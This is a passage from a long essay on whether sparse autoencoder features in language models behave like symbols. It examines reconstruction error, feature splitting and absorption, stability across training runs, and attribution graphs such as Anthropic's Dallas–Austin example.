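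Gurnee suspected that the comparison might be unfair because real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random error spreads evenly over all of them, including many that the model hardly uses. One commenter on Gurnee's post argued that the result could even be a good sign, since an SAE that had found the directions the model uses would make its errors along those directions, where they do the most damage.

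Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with a fairer baseline. They moved each vector the same distance, but in the direction of the difference between two other vectors, which were either real activations or random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Against this baseline, the reconstructions were not unusually harmful on average, although the comparison varied by layer. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, found a threefold excess in OpenLLaMA-3B but used Gurnee's original baseline, so the result has the same weakness.

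In the fairer comparison, an SAE's reconstruction error disturbs the model about as much as an equally long step in the direction that separates the activations for two other texts. This makes the size of the effect less puzzling, but the error still isn't harmless, because noise that later layers filter out should disturb the model much less.

A list of features plus the right amount of error may not be enough to imitate a real activation. GPT-2's output changes little when a real activation vector moves a short distance, a pattern called a plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial vectors from SAE features. Choosing the features to match real statistics and geometry made the vectors more realistic, but they still lacked the plateaus. The team concluded that real activations are not simply "bags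 of SAE latents".

### From persistent error to hypothesis 8c

The argument for Smolensky is that conceptual descriptions of transformers are approximations and only the lower level is exact. A complete and exact conceptual description would have to determine the model's behaviour without reference to the underlying numbers, but descriptions with a readable number of features leave out part of the activation vector, and the model predicts worse without it. Some of what they leave out has not shrunk as dictionaries have grown.

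At the lower level, a transformer's weights and activations describe its computation exactly by construction. It is still unclear whether a description in terms of concepts could also be exact. Persistent reconstruction error settles this question only if the error comes from the level of description. Anders and Bloom's *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists other explanations that people training SAEs saw in 2024: the training might be poor, tokens might need more active features, part of the signal might be dense, or the assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong.

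#### A weak encoder

Classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each vector separately, while an SAE's encoder computes a code in one step. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return the best code every time.

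The earlier example of three directions in a plane shows why one step may not be enough. For a vector (x_1, x_2) near d_1, the sparsest exact code gives feature 1 an activity of x_1 + x_2/√3 on one side of d_1 and x_1 − x_2/√3 on the other. An SAE's encoder computes only one weighted sum per feature, so it can match at most one of these formulas and makes errors on at least one side, even with a perfect dictionary.

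O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that, under general conditions, encoders of this type must leave a gap even where the vectors contain enough information to recover the true codes. In their experiments, more expressive encoders recovered codes better from artificial data and produced more interpretable features from GPT-2.

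The encoder does not seem to explain most of the error in larger models, however. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of several Gemma 2 9B SAEs but replaced the encoders with a greedy search that picks features for each vector one at a time. The total error fell by only 3–5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. The greedy search may have missed better codes, though. The dictionaries had also been trained with the weak encoder, so better encoders might help more if they were used from the start of training.

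#### The wrong shape of feature

In a standard SAE, every feature is a single straight direction, with no structure connecting it to the others. Some of the model's variables may have other shapes. The survey cites a curved representation of how many characters a text contains, which an SAE has to approximate with several straight pieces. More pieces give a better fit, so curvature alone would not set a permanent minimum on the reconstruction error, but it would make a short description inaccurate.

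Changing a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) architecture can reduce its reconstruction error. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) introduces a design in which each general feature has its own small SAE for more specific versions of that feature. A general feature for marriage, for example, had specific features for divorce and engagement. On a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, this design explained more variance than a TopK SAE, and its reconstructions degraded the model's predictions less.

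Claflin added terms for combinations of features, on the theory that "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". Training these terms together with the SAE cut the reconstruction error by 41% and the KL divergence by about half. But almost all of the improvement came from terms that add up the features' separate contributions. On their own, these reduced the KL divergence by 51%, compared with 9% for the terms that multiply features together. The result is good evidence that the plain SAE was far from the best possible, but weaker evidence that it fell short because it lacked combinations of features.

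Delisle and Tan tested a simple correction, removing the dominant direction before training their SAEs and restoring it afterwards. The error outside that direction fell by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models they tested. The degradation caused by splicing the reconstructions into a model fell by up to 44%. Without the correction, their SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. These SAEs were small, with four features per dimension and 64 active at a time. Claflin's initial SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B allowed 1,024 active features out of 50,000 and still left 13.6% of the total variance unexplained.

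A better shape may help or hurt Smolensky's case, depending on whether people can understand what it adds. A hierarchy of marriage, divorce and engagement is still a description in concepts, but a dense block of numbers that corrects the reconstruction is not, even if it reduces the error to zero.

### States and laws

Hypothesis 8c is about processing, while reconstruction error is about one state at a time, so success with one does not guarantee success with the other. A list of features could miss much of an activation vector and still support exact laws, provided that nothing in the missing part affected later steps. Similarly, a chess diagram is a terrible reconstruction of the physical board because it omits the weight, colour and grain of every piece, but it contains everything needed to apply the rules of chess.

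The increase in loss when the reconstruction is spliced into the model is more relevant because it shows whether what the reconstruction misses affects the output. An exact law over features requires that the same features at the same strengths always have the same consequences. The law fails if later layers respond to the reconstruction error and that error can vary while the features stay fixed.

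If the features determine the error, a law over features can take it into account, however large it is. Claflin partly tested this by training a second network to predict an SAE's error from its features. Adding the prediction reduced the error by 23%, so at least that much depended on features the SAE had already found. A better method may or may not predict the rest.

Even if splicing in the features' reconstruction did not raise the loss at all, that would not establish that laws stated in terms of features describe the model's computation. Splicing replaces the activations at one layer, and the other layers still multiply ordinary vectors. According to the survey, Dan Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs, including versions also trained to match later activations, raised the loss less than 45% as much as standard SAEs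 with the same number of active features. However, those trained on the output alone learned different features in different runs and reached the output through different computations from the original model's. Researchers who trace a model's steps from feature to feature have to add error nodes to their graphs to account for what the features miss.

### Low error without symbols

Low reconstruction error would not establish a symbolic level either, because a dictionary without a size limit can store each data point as its own feature. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active feature.

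No real SAE could reach low error just by having enough entries to cover every direction. If vectors were spread evenly over all directions in 4,096 dimensions, an FVU of 0.1 with one active feature would require more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries. So if a dictionary of a million entries achieves low error on new text with a few active features, the activations must have a great deal of structure, but that structure need not match the dictionary. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the directions in their artificial vectors equally common, one SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 directions while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

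A plateau in reconstruction error also doesn't mean that a dictionary has settled. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs for a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Their reconstruction loss had stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data. At that point, dictionaries from separate runs were no more alike than random dictionaries, and they went on converging for over a thousand more passes.

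### Which results would favour Smolensky

Smolensky's thesis would be best supported if the loss added by splicing in reconstructions levelled off above zero on new text and stayed there after researchers had improved the encoder and allowed curved or hierarchical features. The remaining error would also have to vary independently of the features, and attempts to describe it in concepts would have to fail. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found fits part of this pattern because it persists as dictionaries grow and affects the model's predictions. But they measured it with ordinary SAEs, and the improvements from other designs suggest that part of the error comes from the method.

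The opposite result would be that the increase in loss from replacing activations with their reconstructions approaches zero, while the dictionary stays much smaller than its training data and yields the same features in every run. Some reconstruction error could remain if researchers could swap it between unrelated texts without changing the model's predictions. The error would then be irrelevant to the symbolic description, as the grain of wooden chess pieces is to the game.

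The number of active features matters as much as the error. Any SAE can approach perfect reconstruction if enough features are active, but a description with thousands of them per token would be no shorter than the activation vector. Vanishing error would count against 8c only if the list of active features were still short enough to be an account in terms of concepts. OpenAI's formula is discouraging because each doubling of that list removes only about 6% of the error floor.

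## Feature splitting and the dependence on dictionary size

A larger dictionary has lower reconstruction error, but it also contains different features, which makes it harder to treat the features as symbols. A symbol system has a fixed inventory, such as the ten digits or the pieces in chess, and its rules apply to the items in that inventory. The transformer stays the same whatever dictionary size a researcher chooses, so if the list of features depends on that size, at most part of the list can belong to the transformer.

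### Splitting, absorption and composition

A larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three such features, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting need not lose anything, because the narrower features can be combined to recover the general category. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L".

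Absorption is more troublesome. The general feature remains but stays off whenever a certain more specific feature is active. Suppose the word "short" has the activation vector w_1 + w_2, where w_1 and w_2 are orthogonal unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". With one feature for each direction, the word activates two features with a total activity of 2. An SAE could instead learn the single direction (w_1 + w_2)/√2 for "short" and leave the "starts with S" feature off. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the word now activates only one feature, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. This solution therefore has a lower penalty under both L0 and L1. The general feature now means "starts with S, except for 'short'".

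Chanin and colleagues observed this case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature identified words starting with "S" fairly well but was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a linear probe found for an initial "S". This was about a fifth of the general feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, but had no significant effect if the team first removed the probe's direction from the feature.

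The team found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates come from comparing features with the directions of trained probes, which need not be the model's own units. Even so, absorption could explain why some well-labelled features miss texts that fit their labels. Missing these texts also matters for explaining the model, because its behaviour may depend on the general category, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out for punctuation marks.

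Composition merges independent features into one. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each coloured shape, a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vectors perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine features once the dictionary is large enough to hold them.

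Only the six-feature dictionary can describe new combinations of colour and shape. Suppose the training data contain every coloured shape except green triangles. The six features can still describe a green triangle, as "green" plus "triangle". The other dictionary has eight features, one for each combination in the data, and each of its green features also represents a circle or a square. Feature activities cannot be negative, so no feature can subtract the unwanted shape. Describing new combinations of familiar parts is a large part of what symbols are for, and here the sparsity penalty favours the dictionary that cannot do it.

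### The search for canonical units

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units. The set of such units would have to be unique, complete (leaving nothing out) and atomic (containing no unit that breaks down into smaller parts).

To test completeness, the team trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching. A feature counts as novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Adding a novel feature tends to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction. The rest are reconstruction features, which overlap with features already in the smaller dictionary. Adding one tends to make the reconstruction worse because the SAE then includes the same information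 twice, so a reconstruction feature has to replace the features it overlaps with.

The dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 that were novel compared with the dictionary of 768. Adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens that activated this feature, the error was higher than on other tokens by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information altogether, instead of just describing it more coarsely. The largest dictionary was probably incomplete too, since the last doubling in size still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

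Leask and colleagues moved in small steps from the dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288 by adding novel features and swapping groups of reconstruction features. The swaps reduced the average number of active features. Some features in the larger dictionaries closely matched several features in the smaller ones, as expected if they combine those features. The same method worked on two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, although the researchers had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4.

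The test for atomicity was to train an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its own 2,304 features. The parts of the "Einstein" direction included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and words starting with a capital E. Those of the "rugby" direction included sports, Ireland and words starting with "R". In a check on 1,000 features, a language model given only the labels of a feature's parts picked the feature's correct label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

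The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each direction in the meta-SAE with the nearest one from such an SAE made the fit only slightly worse. Many features in large dictionaries therefore seem to combine features from smaller ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it decomposed, and "famous scientist from Germany" describes many people besides Einstein. Much of what makes the direction specific to Einstein may lie in the unexplained 45%. If so, the feature resembles these parts but is not composed of them.

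Leask and colleagues found that no dictionary size was best for every task. They measured how well a single feature could identify properties such as the sentiment of a product review, and the effect of dictionary size differed across eight data sets. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Different random seeds

Their evidence on uniqueness seemed more encouraging. When they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result with TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, changing only the random initialisation of the weights. They paired the features one to one and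 counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B with 131,072 features.

Further runs recovered the missing features only slowly. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had excellent labels, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run responded to fragments inside longer words. The shared fraction fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across runs, which helps explain the 94% that Leask and colleagues found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to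 divide up activation space rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

With many more runs, one can estimate how often each feature comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They call a feature stable if a close match appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. The SAE's design made a large difference:

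| SAE design | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Choosing the most consistent design therefore means accepting a worse reconstruction. Longer training did not remove the instability either, with about 8% of features still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

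The unstable features were active less often, and their labels mostly described surface patterns such as word fragments and capital letters. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features to allow for their lower activity. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although the features' labels could still score well. Recurrence across runs is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the transformer has learned than a good label is.

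Unstable features did not recur individually across runs, but the subspace they spanned in one run closely approximated the subspace they spanned in another. In an artificial test, the team built vectors from 80 directions spread over 32 dimensions and 20 directions confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time. They found the other 20 in only about a quarter of runs, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. Hu and colleagues cite this work as an example of stable structure at a higher level than single features.

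In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace is large. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the features use, is about 450 to 500 out of 768. A random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the squared length of an average vector. Agreement on such a subspace shows that the instability has some structure, but it doesn't identify any concepts.

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They paired features that were active on the same text, then measured how well the two feature spaces aligned. This measure peaked at 0.73, compared with less than 0.04 for random pairs. A stricter measure of whether features that are similar in one model are also similar in the other peaked at 0.22.

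### Crowded features and matching criteria

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with close neighbours tend to be more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because unstable features might come from regions where many sets of directions work equally well. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In SAEs for Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. How often a feature was active distinguished the two only 61% of the time, while a combination of six simple measurements did so 87% of the time.

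A crowded feature might match something by accident simply because it has more chances to. Randomly rotating one of the dictionaries tests this, because it preserves the crowding but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, crowding did not predict matches. In the real dictionaries, matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature's second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. A match in another run thus seems to be the same feature and not a neighbour from a shared subspace. All runs saw the training data in the same order, which may have made matches easier to find. Stability also fell as the number of active features rose, from 64% of features with 64 active at a time to 3% with 256.

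Both studies count features as the same when their directions are similar, but other criteria can give different answers. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. Splitting can produce the first case. For example, a feature for commas and a feature for question marks can share a "punctuation" direction without ever being active on the same token.

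Suvorikova and colleagues therefore treat sameness as a matter of degree. They match two whole dictionaries at once, so that a feature can divide its activity among several counterparts. In one pair of SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, two features both responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". Almost 99% of the first feature's activity, measured by its squared strength, was matched to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second feature's activity. There is no simple answer to whether these are the same feature. If they were symbols there should be one, because a rule about a symbol has to apply to every occurrence of it.

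### Days of the week and other curved families

Dictionaries may disagree in part because the network represents a family of values along a curve. Interpretability researchers often call such curves and surfaces manifolds. Leask and colleagues mention work by Joshua Engels and others in which a cluster of GPT-2 features together reconstructed the names of weekdays as a cycle. An SAE has to use several straight directions to represent such a curve, as it does for the curved representation of a text's length.

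Suppose a network represents the time of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, with all times equally common. An SAE covers the circle with m evenly spaced directions and activates only the nearest one. The average squared error is then

error = ½ − m sin(2π/m) / (4π)

The error is 0.064 with 7 directions, 0.017 with 14, and 0.004 with 28. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a larger dictionary can keep improving indefinitely by splitting features into narrower tiles, even though the network has no further concepts to find.

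The positions of the tiles are also arbitrary. Rotating all m directions by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so two training runs could divide the same circle at different points. Both runs would recover the plane of the circle but not the same individual features, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable features in general. They cite an analysis in which Usha Bhalla and others argue that concepts with several dimensions have several valid SAE descriptions, so we should expect runs to disagree.

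Weekday names are an easier case because they form only seven points on the circle. Seven features can reproduce them exactly, and the points determine where the directions should be. The ambiguity is more serious for families with many values, such as dates and colours. Even for weekdays, a list of seven perfect features would leave out the order of the days, such as Tuesday coming between Monday and Wednesday. The angles between the feature directions contain that information.

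However, a curve in the activations may not be the network's basic unit. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features can produce a curve by being active in overlapping combinations. In their embedding models, small sets of SAE features reproduced the curved arrangements of dates and colour codes.

### Whether symbols can survive a changing inventory

There is now a fairly concrete case against reading SAE features as symbols. Training an SAE with 768 features produces a different set of features from training one with 98,304, and changing the random seed can change the set again. A "starts with S" feature may activate on "short" in one dictionary but not in another. These differences reflect the method, since the transformer is the same in each case.

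One reply is that human vocabularies also vary in how finely they divide the world. A dog breeder says "corgi" where other people say "dog", and both are words. Likewise, a dictionary with one feature for mathematics and another dictionary with separate features for algebra and geometry could both be accurate.

The comparison with human vocabularies works for splitting but not for absorption. A pocket dictionary has fewer words than an unabridged one, but "dog" covers corgis in both. In an SAE with absorption, adding a "corgi" feature can stop the "dog" feature from activating on corgis. Accepting the comparison also means accepting that no single dictionary is the network's own inventory of features. A breeder's vocabulary depends on the breeder's own habits of speech, whereas the researcher chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary.

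Hierarchical SAEs are a more practical response, since they keep both general and specific features. The nested training of Matryoshka SAEs discourages general features from failing to activate on cases they should cover. Muchane and colleagues treat the vector for "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In their design, a specific feature can be active only when its general feature is.

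However, the hierarchy in such a design is partly an assumption. Muchane and colleagues' version has exactly two levels, and each general feature has 16 or 64 specific ones, only one of which can be active at a time. A concept with three levels, or a text about two breeds of dog, does not fit easily. Their better reconstruction is some evidence that language models do arrange concepts in this way. But researchers still choose the numbers, so the inventory still depends on settings that do not come from the transformer.

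### A test for atomic features

Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features offers a more direct answer. It holds that the network has one fixed inventory and that the size of the dictionary determines how much of it an SAE reveals. Besides the uniqueness theorem, which applies to exact sparse sums, they proved a "recovery principle" for dictionaries that are too small. Let p_i be the share of texts in which atomic feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the m most common. Under certain conditions, a well-trained SAE with m features recovers every atomic feature for which

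p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more features pass the test. The guarantee is fairly weak. If the i-th most common feature has a share proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of m, although SAEs in simulations recovered many more.

The theory makes three predictions that do not follow from the usual view that features are unstable and split endlessly. First, many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Second, dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Third, general features that disappear as a dictionary grows should come back when it grows further.

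An example with pets illustrates the last prediction. With room for only one feature, an SAE learns "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet dog" and "pet cat", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Peng and colleagues call mixed directions such as "pet dog" molecules and suspect that many puzzling features are of this kind.

They tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in each of the five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The median overlap was 1% for principal components, a standard set of directions that depends only on how the data vary. The two models' dictionaries also shared about 11,000 features, judged by whether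 the features were active on the same texts.

General features sometimes returned in larger dictionaries. In the dictionary of 512 features, the feature for an initial "a" was active on 96% of the test inputs starting with "ab". In the dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature was active instead. At 131,072 features, the general feature was active on 95% of them, even though "ab" still had its own feature. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, so too strict a limit on the number of active features may be the main cause of splitting.

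These results show that some features depend much less on dictionary size than the early work on splitting suggested. They are also compatible with the low overlap between seeds, because a larger dictionary can share a smaller fraction of its features across seeds but more features in total. For example, 30% of 131,072 is almost three times as many as 42% of 32,768, although those two figures come from different models.

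The theory leaves much of the objection unanswered. About 30% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries did not persist, and a researcher with a single dictionary cannot easily tell which ones. Peng and colleagues use the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, but an even larger dictionary might split these too. The right number of active features is also unknown, and the theory does not determine how much of "music" to subtract from "jazz".

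The evidence on absorption also conflicts. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem, and absorption rates in the survey rose with dictionary size. But Chanin and colleagues' main experiments used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, whereas Peng and colleagues studied vectors that summarise whole texts. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. If general features there keep losing cases as dictionaries grow, even with enough features active at once, the theory will not hold for the vectors that a transformer's layers take as input.

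## Whether transformers compute over features as rules operate on symbols

Even if every SAE found the same features, those features would be symbols in Smolensky's sense only if the transformer manipulated them as symbols. Researchers can now trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers. Some of these traces look like steps in an argument, but the steps would have to follow rules to count as symbol manipulation.

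### What a rule requires

The usual criterion for rules operating on symbols dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* described a machine that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, the machine writes P. It derives "A" from "A&B", and "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C)&(D or E or F)". The rule depends only on the form of the expression, so it also applies to expressions the machine has not processed before.

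A network can produce the same inferences without the rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a network in which activity in a node for A&B causes activity in a node for A. Such a network needs a separate connection from C&D to C, and it can infer nothing from an expression that has no node. On a fixed list of expressions, the network's answers could match the machine's exactly.

The label "A&B" contains an "A", but the node it names does not. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that relabeling a network's nodes does not change the states it goes through, whereas changing the expressions on a classical machine's tape changes what the machine does. They conclude that only the expressions are a medium of computation.

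If a researcher swapped the SAE labels "Texas" and "Meningitis symptoms", the transformer's output would stay the same. This alone is little evidence against treating features as symbols, because English glosses on a computer's symbols don't affect its output either. The computer responds to the symbols' physical form, and the closest equivalent in a transformer is a feature's direction. But a neuron's fixed weight for the "Texas" direction applies only to that feature, while a rule applies to every member of a type. It therefore matters both whether later layers use a feature's direction and whether they treat different features of the same type alike.

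### Features that track a rule without driving it

Formal languages allow a strict test of whether a model uses a feature, because researchers know the rules that generate the text. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-block transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. Over 99% of the strings the models generated were valid.

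The arithmetic expressions put each operator before its arguments, so a writer has to keep count of how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1. Each token fills one missing expression and adds one for each argument it takes, so a binary operator raises the count by 1, a unary operator leaves it unchanged and a digit lowers it by 1. For example, if the first three tokens are a binary operator, a unary operator and a digit, the count rises to 2, stays at 2 and returns to 1, so one more expression will complete the string.

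Menon and colleagues examined an SAE feature that was active exactly when a string needed one more expression to be complete. If the model used this feature as a symbol for "one more", forcing it on should make the model stop early. They fixed the feature at zero, at its largest value, and at the negative of that value. In the examples they give, the model still wrote exactly as many expressions as the string needed (1, 2, 4 or 8). Changing a feature for adjectives likewise had no visible effect on the parts of speech in the model's English.

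The model must keep something like this count, since it almost never makes a mistake. Perhaps later layers read the count from other directions, which the experiment left intact. The feature correlated with a variable in the rule but did not control what the model did next. Hu and colleagues warn that information a researcher can decode from a network may play no part in its computation. Menon and colleagues, however, often found features with causal effects after adding a loss term that rewards them, and the plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M did change the verb.

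### From feature circuits to attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, whose components are SAE features. They start with a number m that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". For each feature, they estimate how m would change if the feature's activity moved from its present value f to its value f′ on a contrasting text:

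effect ≈ (∂m/∂f) × (f′ − f)

They keep the features with large effects, along with any important reconstruction errors, and use a similar method to estimate how these components affect one another. A connection in the resulting circuit can span a whole MLP layer, so it shows that one feature affects another but not how.

Transcoders help here because they imitate the MLP layer itself. Suppose a transcoder feature s adds its direction d_s to the residual stream, and a later feature t reads the stream with encoder direction e_t. If a_s is the activity of s, its direct contribution to t is

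a_s × (d_s · e_t)

The dot product acts like a connection weight between two neurons. Grindrod notes that transcoders and SAEs usually find largely overlapping features, although transcoders favour those that matter to the layer they approximate. Results about transcoder features are therefore also relevant to SAEs.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built on this idea. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Replacing the MLP layers with a transcoder produces what they call a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

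To study a particular prompt, the team holds the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. It also adds back the transcoder's error at every layer and position. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. With those nonlinear steps held constant, the input to each feature before its threshold is a plain sum:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_st

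The weight w_st is the sum of every linear route from s to t, including routes through attention heads. In an attribution graph, the edges are the terms a_s w_st, and the nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces these graphs for models with public weights.

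### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both the Texas features and the "say a capital" features feed into a group that promotes "Austin". Alongside these two steps, the model used a shortcut.

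The team tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named another state's capital. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The team had finalized its labels and groups before seeing these results. It relied most on the changes in output, because its method guarantees some of the effects on other features.

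They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The later steps thus worked on a state the prompt had not mentioned, much as a rule for finding the capital of X should work for any X.

The swap doesn't establish such a rule, however. Capitals are arbitrary facts, so any system has to store them one by one. A conventional program would keep them in a table and use one operation to look up the capital of any state. A network could instead have separate connections from Texas to Austin, from California to Sacramento and so on, each effective only when "say a capital" is active. Both would pass the swap test. Some swaps needed stronger activation than others, and in these cases the new features stood for places that were not US states. A rule restricted to states would not work for other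 places at any activation strength, so this difference suggests that the circuit's response is graded.

### How much of the model the graphs capture

Without its corrections, a replacement model only roughly matches the original. The largest one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235.

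The local replacement model matches the original model perfectly only because error nodes supply whatever the features miss. These nodes have no inputs and no interpretation. In one example graph, they provided a fifth of the input to the other nodes, weighted by how much each node mattered to the output. A path traced back from the output can end in an error node at any step, and only 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders, which write to a single layer. When Claude refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so the refusal could not be traced to its source.

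Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful examples, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

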